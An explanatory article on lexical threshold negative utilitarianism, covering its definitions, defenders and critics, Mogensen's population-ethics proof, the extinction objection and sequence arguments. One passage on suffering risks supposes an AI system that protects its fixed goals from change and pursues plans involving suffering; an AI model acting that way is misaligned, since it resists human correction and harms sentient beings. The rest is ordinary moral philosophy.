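# Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism: extreme suffering and the ranking of AI-driven suffering risks

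## What the view says, who holds it and what a suffering risk is

Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) is the view that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, while enough happiness can outweigh milder suffering. Happiness outweighs suffering when the whole that contains both is good on balance. In *Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) illustrates the difference with a stubbed toe and a minute inside a brazen bull, a hollow metal statue in which ancient executioners reportedly roasted people alive. On LTNU, a pleasant afternoon can outweigh the stubbed toe, but a world that contains the minute in the bull is worse than an empty world, even if a trillion other people there live in bliss. In this debate, extreme suffering means suffering beyond the threshold, wherever a given author sets it.

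LTNU is one form of negative utilitarianism, a family of theories that give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness. Negative utilitarianism is part of suffering-focused ethics, Tomasik's term for moral views, utilitarian or not, that give special priority to preventing suffering. Much of the writing on LTNU comes from people who want to know what to work on and worry that advanced AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

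The word "lexical" refers to the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. In the essay *Value Lexicality*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) illustrates this with pairs of numbers, in which the first number counts tortures and the second counts headaches. Two tortures and four headaches make (−2, −4), and one torture and five headaches make (−1, −5). The first pair is worse because −2 is lower than −1. It would still be worse if the second pair had five billion headaches, because headaches affect the ranking only when the numbers of tortures are equal.

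### Ord's four versions

The name "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism" (LTNU) comes from a critic, the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (February 2013), he sorted negative utilitarianism into four versions and tried to talk friends in the effective altruism movement out of all of them. Ord takes each version to combine consequentialism, the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome, with an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than which. The four versions differ only in their axiology.

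One example compares an empty world with a very happy world that has one flaw. In the first version the flaw is a pinprick, and in the second it is a day of torture, which we assume is beyond the threshold.

| Version | What counts | Great happiness and a pinprick | Great happiness and a day of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Only suffering | Worse than the empty world | Worse than the empty world |
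| Lexical | Both, but any suffering takes precedence over any happiness | Worse | Worse |
| Lexical threshold | Both, but no happiness outweighs suffering beyond the threshold | Better | Worse, however great the happiness |
| Weak | Both, with more weight on suffering | Better | Better, if the happiness is great enough |

The absolute and lexical versions agree on both cases but differ when suffering is equal. Ord imagines a utopia, free of all suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its joy and sink to a life of muzak and potatoes. On the absolute version the loss doesn't matter, since nobody suffers, while on the lexical version happiness breaks the tie and the loss is bad. But suppose the same loss would prevent one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn. A lexical negative utilitarian must then give up the utopia, even if the scent of the rose already makes up for the pain.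 Ord presents the threshold version as the natural way to avoid this result, and then objects to it with an argument from small steps.

On the weak version, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, though the amount needed can be very large. Tomasik suggests that it might take millions of years of happy life to outweigh a minute in the brazen bull. Ord also describes two groups of classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically but end up close to negative utilitarians in practice. One group believes that suffering exceeds happiness in most or all human lives. The other believes only that relieving suffering is often the more effective way to do good, which Ord finds perfectly reasonable.

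### What a threshold view has to specify

Ord defines LTNU as the view that "there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh". This leaves much open, including what the threshold measures. For Tomasik, someone crosses it by suffering more intensely than a certain level. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, also applies it to moments of experience, and accepts that a split second can be enough. Other writers apply it to episodes, and compare a long bout of real pain with any length of mere discomfort. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines LTNU in terms of whole lives, so a life crosses the threshold if it is terrible overall. The threshold could also apply to total suffering across many people. Knutsson mentions a version in which reaching it takes all the horrors in all the world's war zones and torture chambers.

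The same person can cross the threshold on one of these readings and not on another. Someone who spends an hour in agony after a fire and then has fifty good years has crossed a threshold of intensity but may never come near a threshold for lifetimes. How much of the world's suffering crosses the threshold depends just as much on the reading. Vinding points to animals that predators eat alive every second of every day. Mogensen notes that the lifetime threshold could be set so low that it becomes uncertain whether anyone will ever live a life that bad. So two people can both accept LTNU while one thinks the world is full of suffering that nothing outweighs and the other suspects it contains none.

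Ord's definition of the view compares extreme suffering only with happiness, while Tomasik's also compares it with milder suffering. One bad is lexically worse than another if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. Knutsson distinguishes this relation between two bads, such as torture and mild discomfort, from the claim that no amount of some good can counterbalance a given bad. That claim has a restricted form, in which happiness cannot counterbalance the torture but some other good might, and an unrestricted form, in which no good can.

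These two options are hard to separate. Suppose a day of torture were no worse than some enormous number of headaches. On LTNU, some amount of happiness outweighs all those headaches. Replacing the headaches with the torture would make the whole no worse, so the same happiness would outweigh the torture, which LTNU rules out. Anyone who thinks happiness can outweigh any amount of mild suffering, but never torture, therefore has to say that torture is worse than any number of headaches.

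In a separate reply to Ord, Knutsson (2016) describes a way to avoid this problem, which is that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If no amount of happiness is worth more than 1 million units, happiness can outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 500,000 units but never suffering with a disvalue of 2 million. If headaches add up without limit, enough of them also exceed the ceiling, and torture need not be lexically worse than headaches. The drawback is that happiness no longer outweighs every quantity of mild suffering.

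Definitions of LTNU differ on whether it only ranks outcomes or also implies how people should act. The word "utilitarianism" suggests that it does both, and Ord builds consequentialism into every version. Mogensen leaves it out and calls LTNU "a fragment of a population axiology", which by itself implies nothing about how to act. The difference matters because the oldest objection to negative utilitarianism, which R. N. Smart raised in 1958, is that a person who simply minimises suffering ought to destroy the world. Someone who holds LTNU as an axiology may still have to say that an empty world would be better than ours. But as Knutsson and Vinding (2024) point out in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, a theory of value does not by itself settle what is right, and one can combine a bleak one with a prohibition on destroying anything.

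### From Popper to Vinding

Most accounts of the idea begin with a note in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper wrote that, from the moral point of view, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure. His remark contains no threshold. Taken literally, it covers even pinpricks, so it is closer to Ord's lexical version than to LTNU. Vinding's *Point-by-point critique* (2022) of Ord lists an earlier writer, Edmund Gurney (1887), among those who defended something similar to LTNU.

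Smart coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in a reply to Popper. Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind, but they disagree about how broadly he meant the remark Smart was answering. Ord reads it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Vinding replies that the three principles appear in a note to a different chapter, and that Popper elsewhere called fighting suffering a duty without limiting that duty to governments.

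LTNU holds that no happiness makes up for extreme suffering, but that happiness can make up for mild suffering. Critics tend to attribute both claims to anyone who sounds sympathetic to the first. Ord attributes LTNU to the philosopher David Pearce, with the caveat "as far as I understand". *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Knutsson and Tomasik as defenders. The writers most often cited for LTNU differ a good deal in what they have actually endorsed.

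Jamie Mayerfeld's *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) defends a prima facie duty to relieve suffering, one that other duties can sometimes override. Mayerfeld is not a utilitarian, because he denies that happiness and suffering are all that matters morally. According to Knutsson, Mayerfeld claims that the lifelong bliss of any number of other people cannot counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person. Knutsson adds that he does not know whether Mayerfeld would allow some good other than bliss to do so. Vinding lists Mayerfeld's position among views similar to weak negative utilitarianism, but this claim about torture fits poorly with Ord's weak version, on which enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering.

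Tomasik gives one of the clearest definitions of LTNU and does not endorse it. He starts from three intuitions that cannot all be true:

- Happiness can outweigh small pains.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other.
- No number of days in heaven could outweigh a day in hell, which he pictures as drowning in lava with one's capacity for pain intact.

Rejecting the first leads to plain negative utilitarianism, rejecting the second to LTNU, and rejecting the third to the weak version. Tomasik writes, "I don't know which view I subscribe to". He also thinks the choice matters little in practice. He estimates that a typical traditional utilitarian expects the future to hold between one and ten times as much pleasure as pain, and certainly no more than a thousand times as much. Even on the weak version, he would require more than a million times as much.

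In the 2016 essay on value lexicality, an introduction to the literature, Knutsson goes no further than calling it "plausible" that some torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort and that no good can counterbalance some bads. He moves further from LTNU in *My moral view* (2023), where he rejects the need for any overarching moral theory, including consequentialism, and says that he does not favour ranking moral principles lexically. Reducing extreme suffering still matters most to him, ahead of other things he considers bad in themselves, such as humiliation and ruined lives. He also holds that nothing has positive value. If that is right, happiness cannot outweigh even a stubbed toe, and the second half of LTNU is false.

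Vinding comes closest to the full view. His principle of sympathy for intense suffering is that we should minimise moments of suffering that the sufferer finds both unbearable and impossible for any good to outweigh. He applies the principle within a life as well as between lives, and concedes that it makes a split second of such suffering worse than any duration of suffering the victim can still consent to. But he says that it is "not a utilitarian view as such", since other things may have value too. He also doubts the mild half of LTNU, finding it far from clear that one may impose even a pinprick on someone for the sake of happiness. The main thesis of his book, that reducing suffering deserves foremost priority in practice, is weaker than the principle, and a reader can accept it without accepting any lexical claim.

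### Suffering risks and the two organisations

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to all expected future suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses an earlier wording by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". An s-risk would involve far more suffering than factory farming, which DiGiovanni gives as an example of how a single development can multiply suffering. Meat producers killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion by 2020.

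DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing some other large goal, such as running vast numbers of simulations whose inhabitants can suffer. Whether digital minds can suffer is disputed. In an agential s-risk, someone causes the harm on purpose, for instance a vengeful ruler with powerful technology. A natural s-risk involves suffering that nobody causes or prevents, like that of wild animals now. AI bears most directly on the incidental and agential kinds. Because software can be copied, AI could do far more work than human labour allows, and an AI system that pursues fixed goals has reason to keep those goals from changing. If its plans involved suffering, as an aim or a means, that suffering could last for a very long time.

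S-risks and LTNU are separate ideas. The threshold in LTNU concerns how bad an experience is, while an s-risk is defined by the scale of the suffering. The suffering of one person burning to death crosses almost any author's threshold, but it is not an s-risk. A classical utilitarian who doesn't believe in thresholds can still want to prevent astronomical suffering.

Two organisations produce much of the work on the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity registered in England and Wales, published DiGiovanni's guide and lists a case for suffering-focused ethics among its basic texts, but neither commits it to LTNU. DiGiovanni deliberately draws on a range of moral views to support working on s-risks. Some give intense suffering lexical priority, some merely give suffering more weight, and another holds that creating miserable lives is bad while creating happy ones is at best neutral.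 He also argues from moral uncertainty that people who disagree about what is good mostly agree that severe suffering is bad.

Publications from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit where Vinding works as a researcher, lean further towards absolute priority. In the introduction it hosts, Knutsson and Vinding write that, in their own view, preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating positive value, if any such value exists. They also count much looser positions as suffering-focused. The Center's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) is a book of essays on theories that deny intrinsic positive value. On such theories happiness cannot outweigh even a headache, so a minimalist needs no threshold to deny that it outweighs torture. The organisation's shared commitment is to reducing suffering, and its writers argue for lexical views in their own names.

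## Arguments that some suffering cannot be outweighed

### Judgements about cases

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a city whose citizens live in splendour and contentment. Under one of its buildings, a child sits naked in its own excrement, thin and covered in sores. If anyone relieved the child's misery, the city's happiness would end within the hour. All the citizens eventually learn of the child, and most come to terms with it, but now and then one walks out of the city and never returns. Many readers hope they would leave too, which suggests they think no amount of happiness makes up for such suffering.

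William James used a similar case in 1891, in which millions of people live in permanent happiness on the condition that one person far away lives a life of lonely torture. Mayerfeld uses the case to support his claim that other people's bliss cannot counterbalance lifelong torture.

Mogensen thinks readers of Le Guin are reacting to the wrong of using the child, rather than judging that the city's happiness cannot outweigh her suffering. Walking away does nothing for her, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to make the world better. Someone can think it wrong to use a child like this, whatever the benefit, without having any view on whether Omelas is better than an empty field. In Mogensen's variant of the story, the child lives in a far-off country and the city's happiness does not depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy the city. He then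 no longer feels that the city's delights are too little to justify leaving her there. Mayerfeld, by contrast, reports that his intuition about James's case survives even when nobody uses the suffering as a means to anything.

Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that the child in Omelas is an exceedingly mild example compared with how bad suffering can get. A defender of LTNU can set the threshold at suffering far worse than hers. Vinding adds that the revised story involves destroying a flourishing city, which people may oppose because destruction is bad in itself or because they favour the status quo. He would rather start from an empty world and ask whether it would be better to create the happy people and the sufferer together. That question is closer to what LTNU is about, but Mogensen's explanation could apply again,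 because whoever creates the sufferer has done something to her and our reluctance may be about that act.

Distance may also distort the judgement. Vinding observes that few of us would accept a hundred dollars if it meant an hour of the worst imaginable torture for someone else. He suggests that we have an equally strong obligation to give away a hundred dollars to prevent it, but that omission bias, the tendency to judge harms we allow more leniently than harms we cause, hides this from us. If so, the weak reaction to the far-off child is the one to distrust. But a classical utilitarian would refuse the trade too, because a hundred dollars is a small gain.

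A thought experiment from the 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the choice self-interested, which avoids the question of complicity. In it, a perfectly rational person cares only about their own pleasure and suffering and knows what every experience would feel like. They will live through every life in the world they choose, one after another. The offer is 70 years of the worst conceivable torture followed by any amount of happiness, even love, awe and bliss that last until the heat death of the universe. Supporters of LTNU expect the person to refuse. If they are right, and if a world is as good as it would be for someone who lived every life in it, no amount of happiness outweighs the torture.

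One objection is that we cannot grasp such quantities of bliss. We picture a billion years of joy much as we picture a trillion, so our refusal to accept torture in exchange is poor evidence of what an ideally informed person would do. Supporters answer that people theorising in comfort cannot grasp the torture either, and that we remember little of what severe pain was like. Both points seem right, but the first weakens the case for refusing and the second strengthens it.

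The set-up is also circular. The ideal chooser weighs pleasure and suffering in exact proportion to their significance, so predicting the choice requires already knowing whether the torture is significant enough to outweigh any amount of bliss. The case can still help show what someone believes, and it was originally presented as an intuition pump rather than a proof. It gives a person who would sincerely take the deal no reason to accept LTNU.

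The step from one life to many needs its own defence. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a critic's essay, summarises the lexical view as a refusal to let one person suffer extremely so that others can be happy, and likens this to refusing to suffer extremely for one's own happiness. The two refusals differ, because someone might accept the 70 years for their own sake and still object to imposing them on a stranger. The thought experiment has one person live every life, so it leaves out what troubled Popper most, which was one person suffering for another's pleasure.

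Testimony gives some idea of the suffering we fail to imagine. One man with cluster headaches, which cause attacks of extreme pain around one eye, compares an attack to someone pushing a finger or a pencil into his eyeball and not stopping. He has thought of jumping off his building if it didn't end. A patient with akathisia, a disorder of unbearable restlessness, likens it to being continually doused with petrol and set alight. These accounts are good evidence of how bad suffering gets, but weaker evidence that nothing could outweigh it. The man with cluster headaches holds on because he knows the attack will pass and the next may be years away, so the rest of his life still matters to him. But interviews leave out people who killed themselves during an attack, and they may have judged differently.

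Surveys could show how widely people share these judgements, but not merely by finding that people give suffering more weight than happiness. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* describes a 2022 study in which most people's intuitions about whole populations had this asymmetry. According to the paper, applying the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report makes the world's total negative. Both findings fit Ord's weak version as well as they fit LTNU. To distinguish the two views, a survey would have to ask whether any amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering, and let people answer that none could.

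### Adding up welfare without a single scale

The forum debate also produced a narrower point about logic, which holds even for someone who would take the 70 years. Total utilitarianism doesn't by itself imply that happiness can outweigh any suffering. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare impartially and prefer the world with the largest sum. If welfare can be measured by a single ordinary number, a large enough positive number can cancel any negative one, but adding up welfare doesn't require measuring it that way.

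Suppose we describe a world by a pair (S, H), where S counts units of catastrophic suffering and H records all other welfare. To combine two groups of people, we add the pairs part by part, so (1, −4) and (0, 10) make (1, 6). As with Knutsson's tortures and headaches, we compare the first numbers and use the second only to break ties. Here, a lower S is better. This scheme counts everyone equally and sums over everyone, but it still ranks (0, 3) above (1, 1,000,000), and would do so however large H was in the second world.

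Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive quantity, however small, exceed any other. Lexically ordered pairs of numbers lack this property. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derives ordinary numbers from rational preferences, but it assumes continuity, an axiom about small chances that someone with a lexical ranking rejects.

So a utilitarian can consistently deny that everything can be outweighed. That doesn't show that suffering has this structure. The pairs also assume that S counts only bad things, so nothing good can cancel a unit of it. If some happiness were good enough to count in the first place of the pair too, with the opposite sign, it could make up for torture, even if torture were worse than any number of headaches.

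### Mogensen's proof

Mogensen's argument for LTNU does not start from a direct judgement about torture and bliss. In a paper that Mogensen published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024, after circulating it as a working paper in 2022, he derives LTNU from assumptions about which populations are better than others. Three are structural:

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
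- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Separability:** the ranking of two populations does not change when we add the same unaffected people to both.

The other two premises concern lives that are not worth living. The torture premise is that some number of terrible, tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. Its appeal is that the opposite view, called the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, is hard to accept. In Tim Mulgan's formulation, a vast population of people with slightly bad lives is worse than ten billion people living long lives of unalloyed agony. The remaining premise, which Mogensen calls "always outweighable", is that adding good lives makes things worse if enough bad lives come with them. It applies to bad lives of every kind, including those only just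 not worth living.

The proof first strengthens the torture premise so that it applies to a single tortured life rather than some number of them. Suppose that ten billion tortured lives (T) are worse than any number of lives barely not worth living (L). The question is then whether one T life could be at least as good as, say, a million L lives.

1. If it were, we could add another T to both sides. By separability, two T lives would be at least as good as a million L lives and one T.
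2. We could instead add a million L lives to both sides. One T and a million L lives would then be at least as good as two million L lives.
3. By transitivity, two T lives would be at least as good as two million L lives.
4. Repeating this, we reach the result that ten billion T lives are at least as good as ten million billion L lives. This contradicts the torture premise.

The same contradiction follows whatever number replaces the million. By completeness, one T life must therefore be worse than any number of L lives.

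Suppose we add any number of happy lives, however happy, to any population. By the always-outweighable premise, adding some number of L lives as well would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One T life is worse than that many L lives, and by separability this remains true with the original population and all the happy lives in the background. By transitivity, adding the happy lives and one T life is worse than adding nobody, which is what LTNU claims. More happy lives might require more L lives to outweigh them, but one T life is worse than any number of L lives, so no number of happy lives can outweigh it.

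The torture premise is already a lexical claim about two kinds of bad life, and the proof uses the always-outweighable premise to extend it to happiness. The argument should therefore trouble people who think torture is worse than any number of minor ills but believe enough bliss could make up for it. Those who would trade torture against minor ills can reject the torture premise. Tomasik's and Vinding's thresholds also imply that an hour of agony in an otherwise good life cannot be outweighed, but the argument does not establish this because it concerns whole lives. A parallel proof about episodes would need separability within a life, which is less secure because the value of one episode may depend on what comes before and after it.

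### What each way out costs

Mogensen treats the proof as a puzzle in which every solution has a drawback, and he does not claim that we should accept LTNU. He says he cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity.

Separability is slightly easier to doubt. Average utilitarians reject it because they think whether an extra life makes things better depends on how well off everyone else is, including people in parts of the universe we cannot affect and people long dead. Derek Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

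Mogensen finds it plausible that some populations are not comparable, which would make completeness false. But the proof uses completeness only to extend the conclusion from many tortured lives to one. The other premises alone imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, cannot be outweighed. They also imply that adding even one tortured life, along with any number of happy ones, is never at least as good as adding nobody.

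One can reject the torture premise by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen describes the slightly bad lives as spent in a stupor, with an occasional, faintly irritating buzzing noise. If such a life has a value of −1 and a life of agony has a value of −1,000,000, then more than ten million billion of the slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Total utilitarians who measure the value of lives in ordinary numbers already have to accept this. Some population ethicists say they can't see what is repugnant about the conclusion, and Mogensen suggests that his proof is a reason to judge them less harshly.

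A compromise is to say that the agony is neither better nor worse than enough of the buzzing. This requires giving up completeness and achieves little, because it still implies that the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with some number of tortured lives, however many blissful lives that future also had.

Denying the remaining premise, the always-outweighable premise, means accepting that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of lives barely not worth living. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) also discusses a theory with this result, lexical total utilitarianism. It gives each life a pair of numbers, the first for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second for trivial pleasures and pains. As with the pairs above, we add them part by part and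 compare the first numbers first, but here the first number can be positive or negative.

Let an excellent life be (1, 0), a barely bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−5, 0). One excellent life and a billion barely bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000), which is better than (0, 0) because the first number takes precedence, so the always-outweighable premise is false. The tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives, as the torture premise requires. But six excellent lives and one tortured life add up to (1, 0), so happiness can outweigh torture. Southan, who wrote a summary of Mogensen's paper, likewise concludes that without the always-outweighable premise, it might be possible to outweigh tortured lives. Jacob Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a refined version in which an advantage in the first number takes absolute precedence only above a certain size.

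Rejecting the always-outweighable premise means accepting that a few splendid lives can make the whole an improvement even when it includes an unlimited number of people whose lives are not worth living. Mogensen grants that many will find this repugnant. The premise also affects how we judge the world as it is, since most animals are small and short-lived, and their lives may fall just short of being worth living. About 20 billion chickens and some 10,000 trillion ants are alive at a time. Numbers like these could easily make the world bad on balance if the premise is true, but if it is false, the best human lives might justify all of these animal lives. Mogensen tells his interviewer to be suspicious of that second conclusion because it suits humans so well.

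However, many natural supporters of the always-outweighable premise will find one argument against it awkward. If you reject Parfit's original Repugnant Conclusion, you think that some number of excellent lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living. If you also think that enough lives barely worth living can make up for any number barely not worth living, then the excellent lives can make up for any number of barely bad lives too, because they are better than all those barely good ones. Given some technical assumptions, it follows that the always-outweighable premise is false. Many people accept the torture premise because they dislike trading the very bad for large numbers of the slightly bad. If they feel the same about trading the very good for the slightly good, they have a reason to reject the always-outweighable premise, and with it the proof. For them, the proof gives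 more support to the claim that torture is in a class of its own among bad things than to the claim that no good thing is in the same class.

### The extinction objection

Mogensen considers LTNU's apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback. On this view, if the future will contain even one life beyond the threshold, it would be better for no further lives to begin, however good the others would be. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp has some sympathy with this reasoning, but most people take its conclusion as a reason to reject LTNU.

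The size of the future makes it hard to defend the view by setting the threshold extremely low, or by saying that only a very large number of tortured lives cannot be outweighed. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10^28. Suppose it takes ten billion (10^10) tortured lives before happiness can no longer compensate. For the expected number to stay below that, each person's chance of such a life must be below 10^10 / 10^28 = 10^−18, or one in a billion billion. If a single tortured life is enough, the chance must be below 10^−28 to keep the expected number under one.

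Human extinction would not necessarily end all suffering. Smart imagined a weapon that kills every human painlessly. As Mogensen notes in his 2023 report, this would leave other animals alive, so it need not minimise suffering overall. An engineered pandemic would probably spare most distantly related species. Vinding adds that humanity might go on to abolish suffering or reduce the number of wild animals, and that sentient life could evolve again after a catastrophe and fare worse. If AI systems replaced humanity, they might also be capable of suffering, perhaps more than we are. Under LTNU, whether human extinction would be good therefore depends on what would follow it. These points don't address the permanent end of all sentient life, which is the harder case.

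LTNU, as Mogensen defines it, only ranks populations, so one can accept it and still think that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, or that our own lives would lose much of their meaning if nobody came after us. Vinding goes further and argues that LTNU doesn't even settle which outcome is better overall, since it compares terrible lives only with good ones. Murder and rights violations could be bad enough to make a violent extinction worse than survival. The badness of death itself is a weaker reason to think so because, as he points out, an earlier extinction would probably mean fewer deaths in total.

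His reply also doesn't cover an extinction in which everyone freely decides not to have children. In that case, he questions whether the outcome would be bad at all, and suggests that evolution may have biased us towards existence almost no matter what. He also complains that Mogensen calls the implications of LTNU "disturbing" but not the implications of rejecting it. The complaint is fair, since one alternative is accepting that enough faint buzzing is worse than ten billion lives of agony.

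Rival theories also face versions of the world destruction objection. Knutsson argues in *The World Destruction Argument* (2021) that traditional utilitarianism would require someone to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if that maximised total welfare. It would also favour destroying a world whose future held more suffering than happiness. Traditional utilitarians therefore can't use the objection to show that their theory is better. A non-consequentialist can still use it against all these theories, but not against someone who holds LTNU only as a ranking of outcomes and accepts a strict prohibition on killing.

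Even someone who finds the ranking convincing has reasons not to act on it. Nobody should be certain of a contested view in population ethics, and a mistake that led to extinction would be permanent. When several groups can each take such a step alone, the group most convinced that it is right decides for all the others, even if nine out of ten have concluded that it would be a disaster. People who give priority to suffering also need the cooperation of those who don't, and would lose it by threatening what the others value most. Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that arguments that some suffering cannot be outweighed should make us somewhat less certain that extinction would be very bad, but that he suspects it would be.

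## Where to place the threshold

Under LTNU, a day of torture must be worse than any number of headaches, unless the value of happiness has a ceiling. Critics challenge this claim with a sequence argument (also called a spectrum or continuum argument), which moves from the torture to the headaches in small steps, each making the suffering slightly less intense but much greater in quantity. Anyone who believes in a threshold then has to say where it lies and what changes there.

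### From 500 degrees to 50

*Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) adapts an example from Tomasik. In the first case, a person burns at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. In the second, the person burns at 490 degrees for ten days, in the third at 480 degrees for 100 days, and so on. After 45 steps, the person spends 10^45 days at 50 degrees. For comparison, the universe is about 5 × 10^12 days old.

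It is hard to deny that ten days at 490 degrees are worse than one day at 500. The argument assumes that each further step, to a slightly lower temperature for a longer time, also makes things worse. By transitivity, enough time at an uncomfortable temperature is then worse than a day of burning. A defender of LTNU who accepts transitivity has to find a step that does not make things worse.

Vinding first replies that temperature is not the same as suffering. Touching an object at 200 degrees for a split second may not hurt, while prolonged contact with an iron rod at 100 degrees causes agony. Someone who spent years at 50 degrees would soon feel much worse than uncomfortably hot. One can therefore agree that the last case is worse than the first and still believe that no number of merely uncomfortable moments adds up to a day of burning.

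This answers the example but not the argument, because a critic can replace the degrees with levels of felt pain, and the long durations with many people who each suffer only briefly. The last case then really does contain only mild discomfort, and the defender still has to reject a step.

### Consent and sharp lines

Vinding places the threshold at the point where the sufferer can no longer consent to the suffering. This point doesn't come at a fixed temperature or after a fixed time. A constant pain may be endurable for an hour and unbearable after that, and two people in the same hot water may reach the limit at different times. Vinding allows that unbearableness comes in degrees, but adds that there is still a difference between perfectly bearable and completely unbearable states, even if the boundary is blurred. Baldness is similarly real even though no single hair makes the difference.

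That is right about the two ends, but the middle steps cause the trouble. We still need to know how completely unbearable suffering compares with suffering that is almost unbearable, or that the victim would accept one minute and refuse the next.

The philosopher Justin Klocksiem draws a sharp line between discomfort and genuine pain. *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) calls such a line abrupt but gradual, because any genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort, yet genuine pain starts out faint and grows stronger. Vinding compares it to a line that most people already accept. For a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain, one faintly unpleasant moment is worse than any number of neutral ones. Genuine pain might add a new dimension of badness in the same way, perhaps because a second brain circuit becomes active.

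One objection is that, unlike neutral moments, discomfort has some badness to add up. Vinding replies that discomfort has no badness in the new dimension either. This reply is consistent, but it assumes the dimension that the critic doubts. Klocksiem's line is also too low for LTNU, because a stubbed toe is genuinely painful and LTNU needs happiness to be able to outweigh it. Vinding mentions the option of a further line between genuine pain and unbearable suffering, but then two almost identical agonies would fall on opposite sides of it.

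### Three seconds of torment

Some lexical views have no single step at which one instance of a bad is worse than any number of instances of the next milder bad. *Value superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) distinguishes two relations between goods, and *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) restates them for bads. One bad is strongly inferior to another if a single instance of it is worse than any number of instances of the other. It is weakly inferior if some number of instances of it is worse than any number of instances of the other.

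Suppose that each second of torment has a disvalue of 1, and that *n* stubbed toes together have a disvalue of 2.5(1 − 0.8^*n*). The first stub adds 0.5, the second 0.4 and the third 0.32. Three stubs total 1.22, which outweighs one second of torment, and eight total 2.08, which outweighs two. But the total never reaches 2.5, so no number of stubs outweighs three seconds. Torment is therefore weakly but not strongly inferior to stubbed toes.

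Now take the sequence of one stub, one second of torment, two seconds and three seconds. Enough instances of each item outweigh one instance of the next:

- Three stubs outweigh one second of torment.
- Three separate seconds outweigh a bout of two seconds.
- Two bouts of two seconds outweigh a bout of three.

Yet no number of stubs outweighs the three-second bout. The chain of comparisons fails because replacing each of the three seconds with three stubs gives nine stubs, whose total disvalue is only 2.16, rather than three times 1.22. A sequence argument is therefore invalid if it relies only on each bad being outweighed by enough of its milder neighbour.

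However, in an earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that sequences like this must contain an abrupt break, though a less drastic one than critics had supposed. Here the break lies between the stub and the second of torment, because enough seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubs.

The formula violates separability. Three stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, but if ten more stubbed toes are added to both sides, the side with the torment becomes worse, with a disvalue of 3.23 against 2.36. Whether a doctor should spare one patient a second of torment or three patients a stubbed toe would then depend on how many toes people have stubbed elsewhere. By Mogensen's reasoning from many tortured lives to one, any view that accepts weak inferiority without strong inferiority must give up separability, completeness or transitivity.

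Diminishing disvalue can also look ad hoc, because the thousandth victim's stubbed toe hurts as much as the first victim's. Vinding replies that each stubbed toe may add the same amount of disvalue when we compare stubbed toes with each other, and that the added disvalue diminishes only when we compare them with something more intense. But this measures the same stubbed toes in two ways, and choices that involve both stubbed toes and torment need a single verdict. The model is easier to accept within one life, where a long bout of torment may be worse than its individual seconds added together.

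### Degrees of truth

Sequence arguments normally assume that "this is worse than that" is either true or false. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson, 2021) questions this assumption. In many-valued logic, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. "He is bald" becomes slightly truer with each hair a man loses, and the truth of claims about badness might change just as gradually.

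Transitivity then comes in several versions, and whether the sequence argument is valid depends on which one is used. Suppose it is 0.9 true that A is at least as bad as B, and 0.8 true that B is at least as bad as C. The versions differ on how true it must be that A is at least as bad as C.

| Version of transitivity | Minimum truth of "A is at least as bad as C" | Does a lexical claim about the two ends force an equally true one at some step? |
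|---|---|---|
| The smaller of the two degrees | 0.8 | Yes, whatever the degree |
| The product of the two | 0.72 | Yes if the claim is completely true, but not if it is only highly true |
| Their sum minus one | 0.7 | No |

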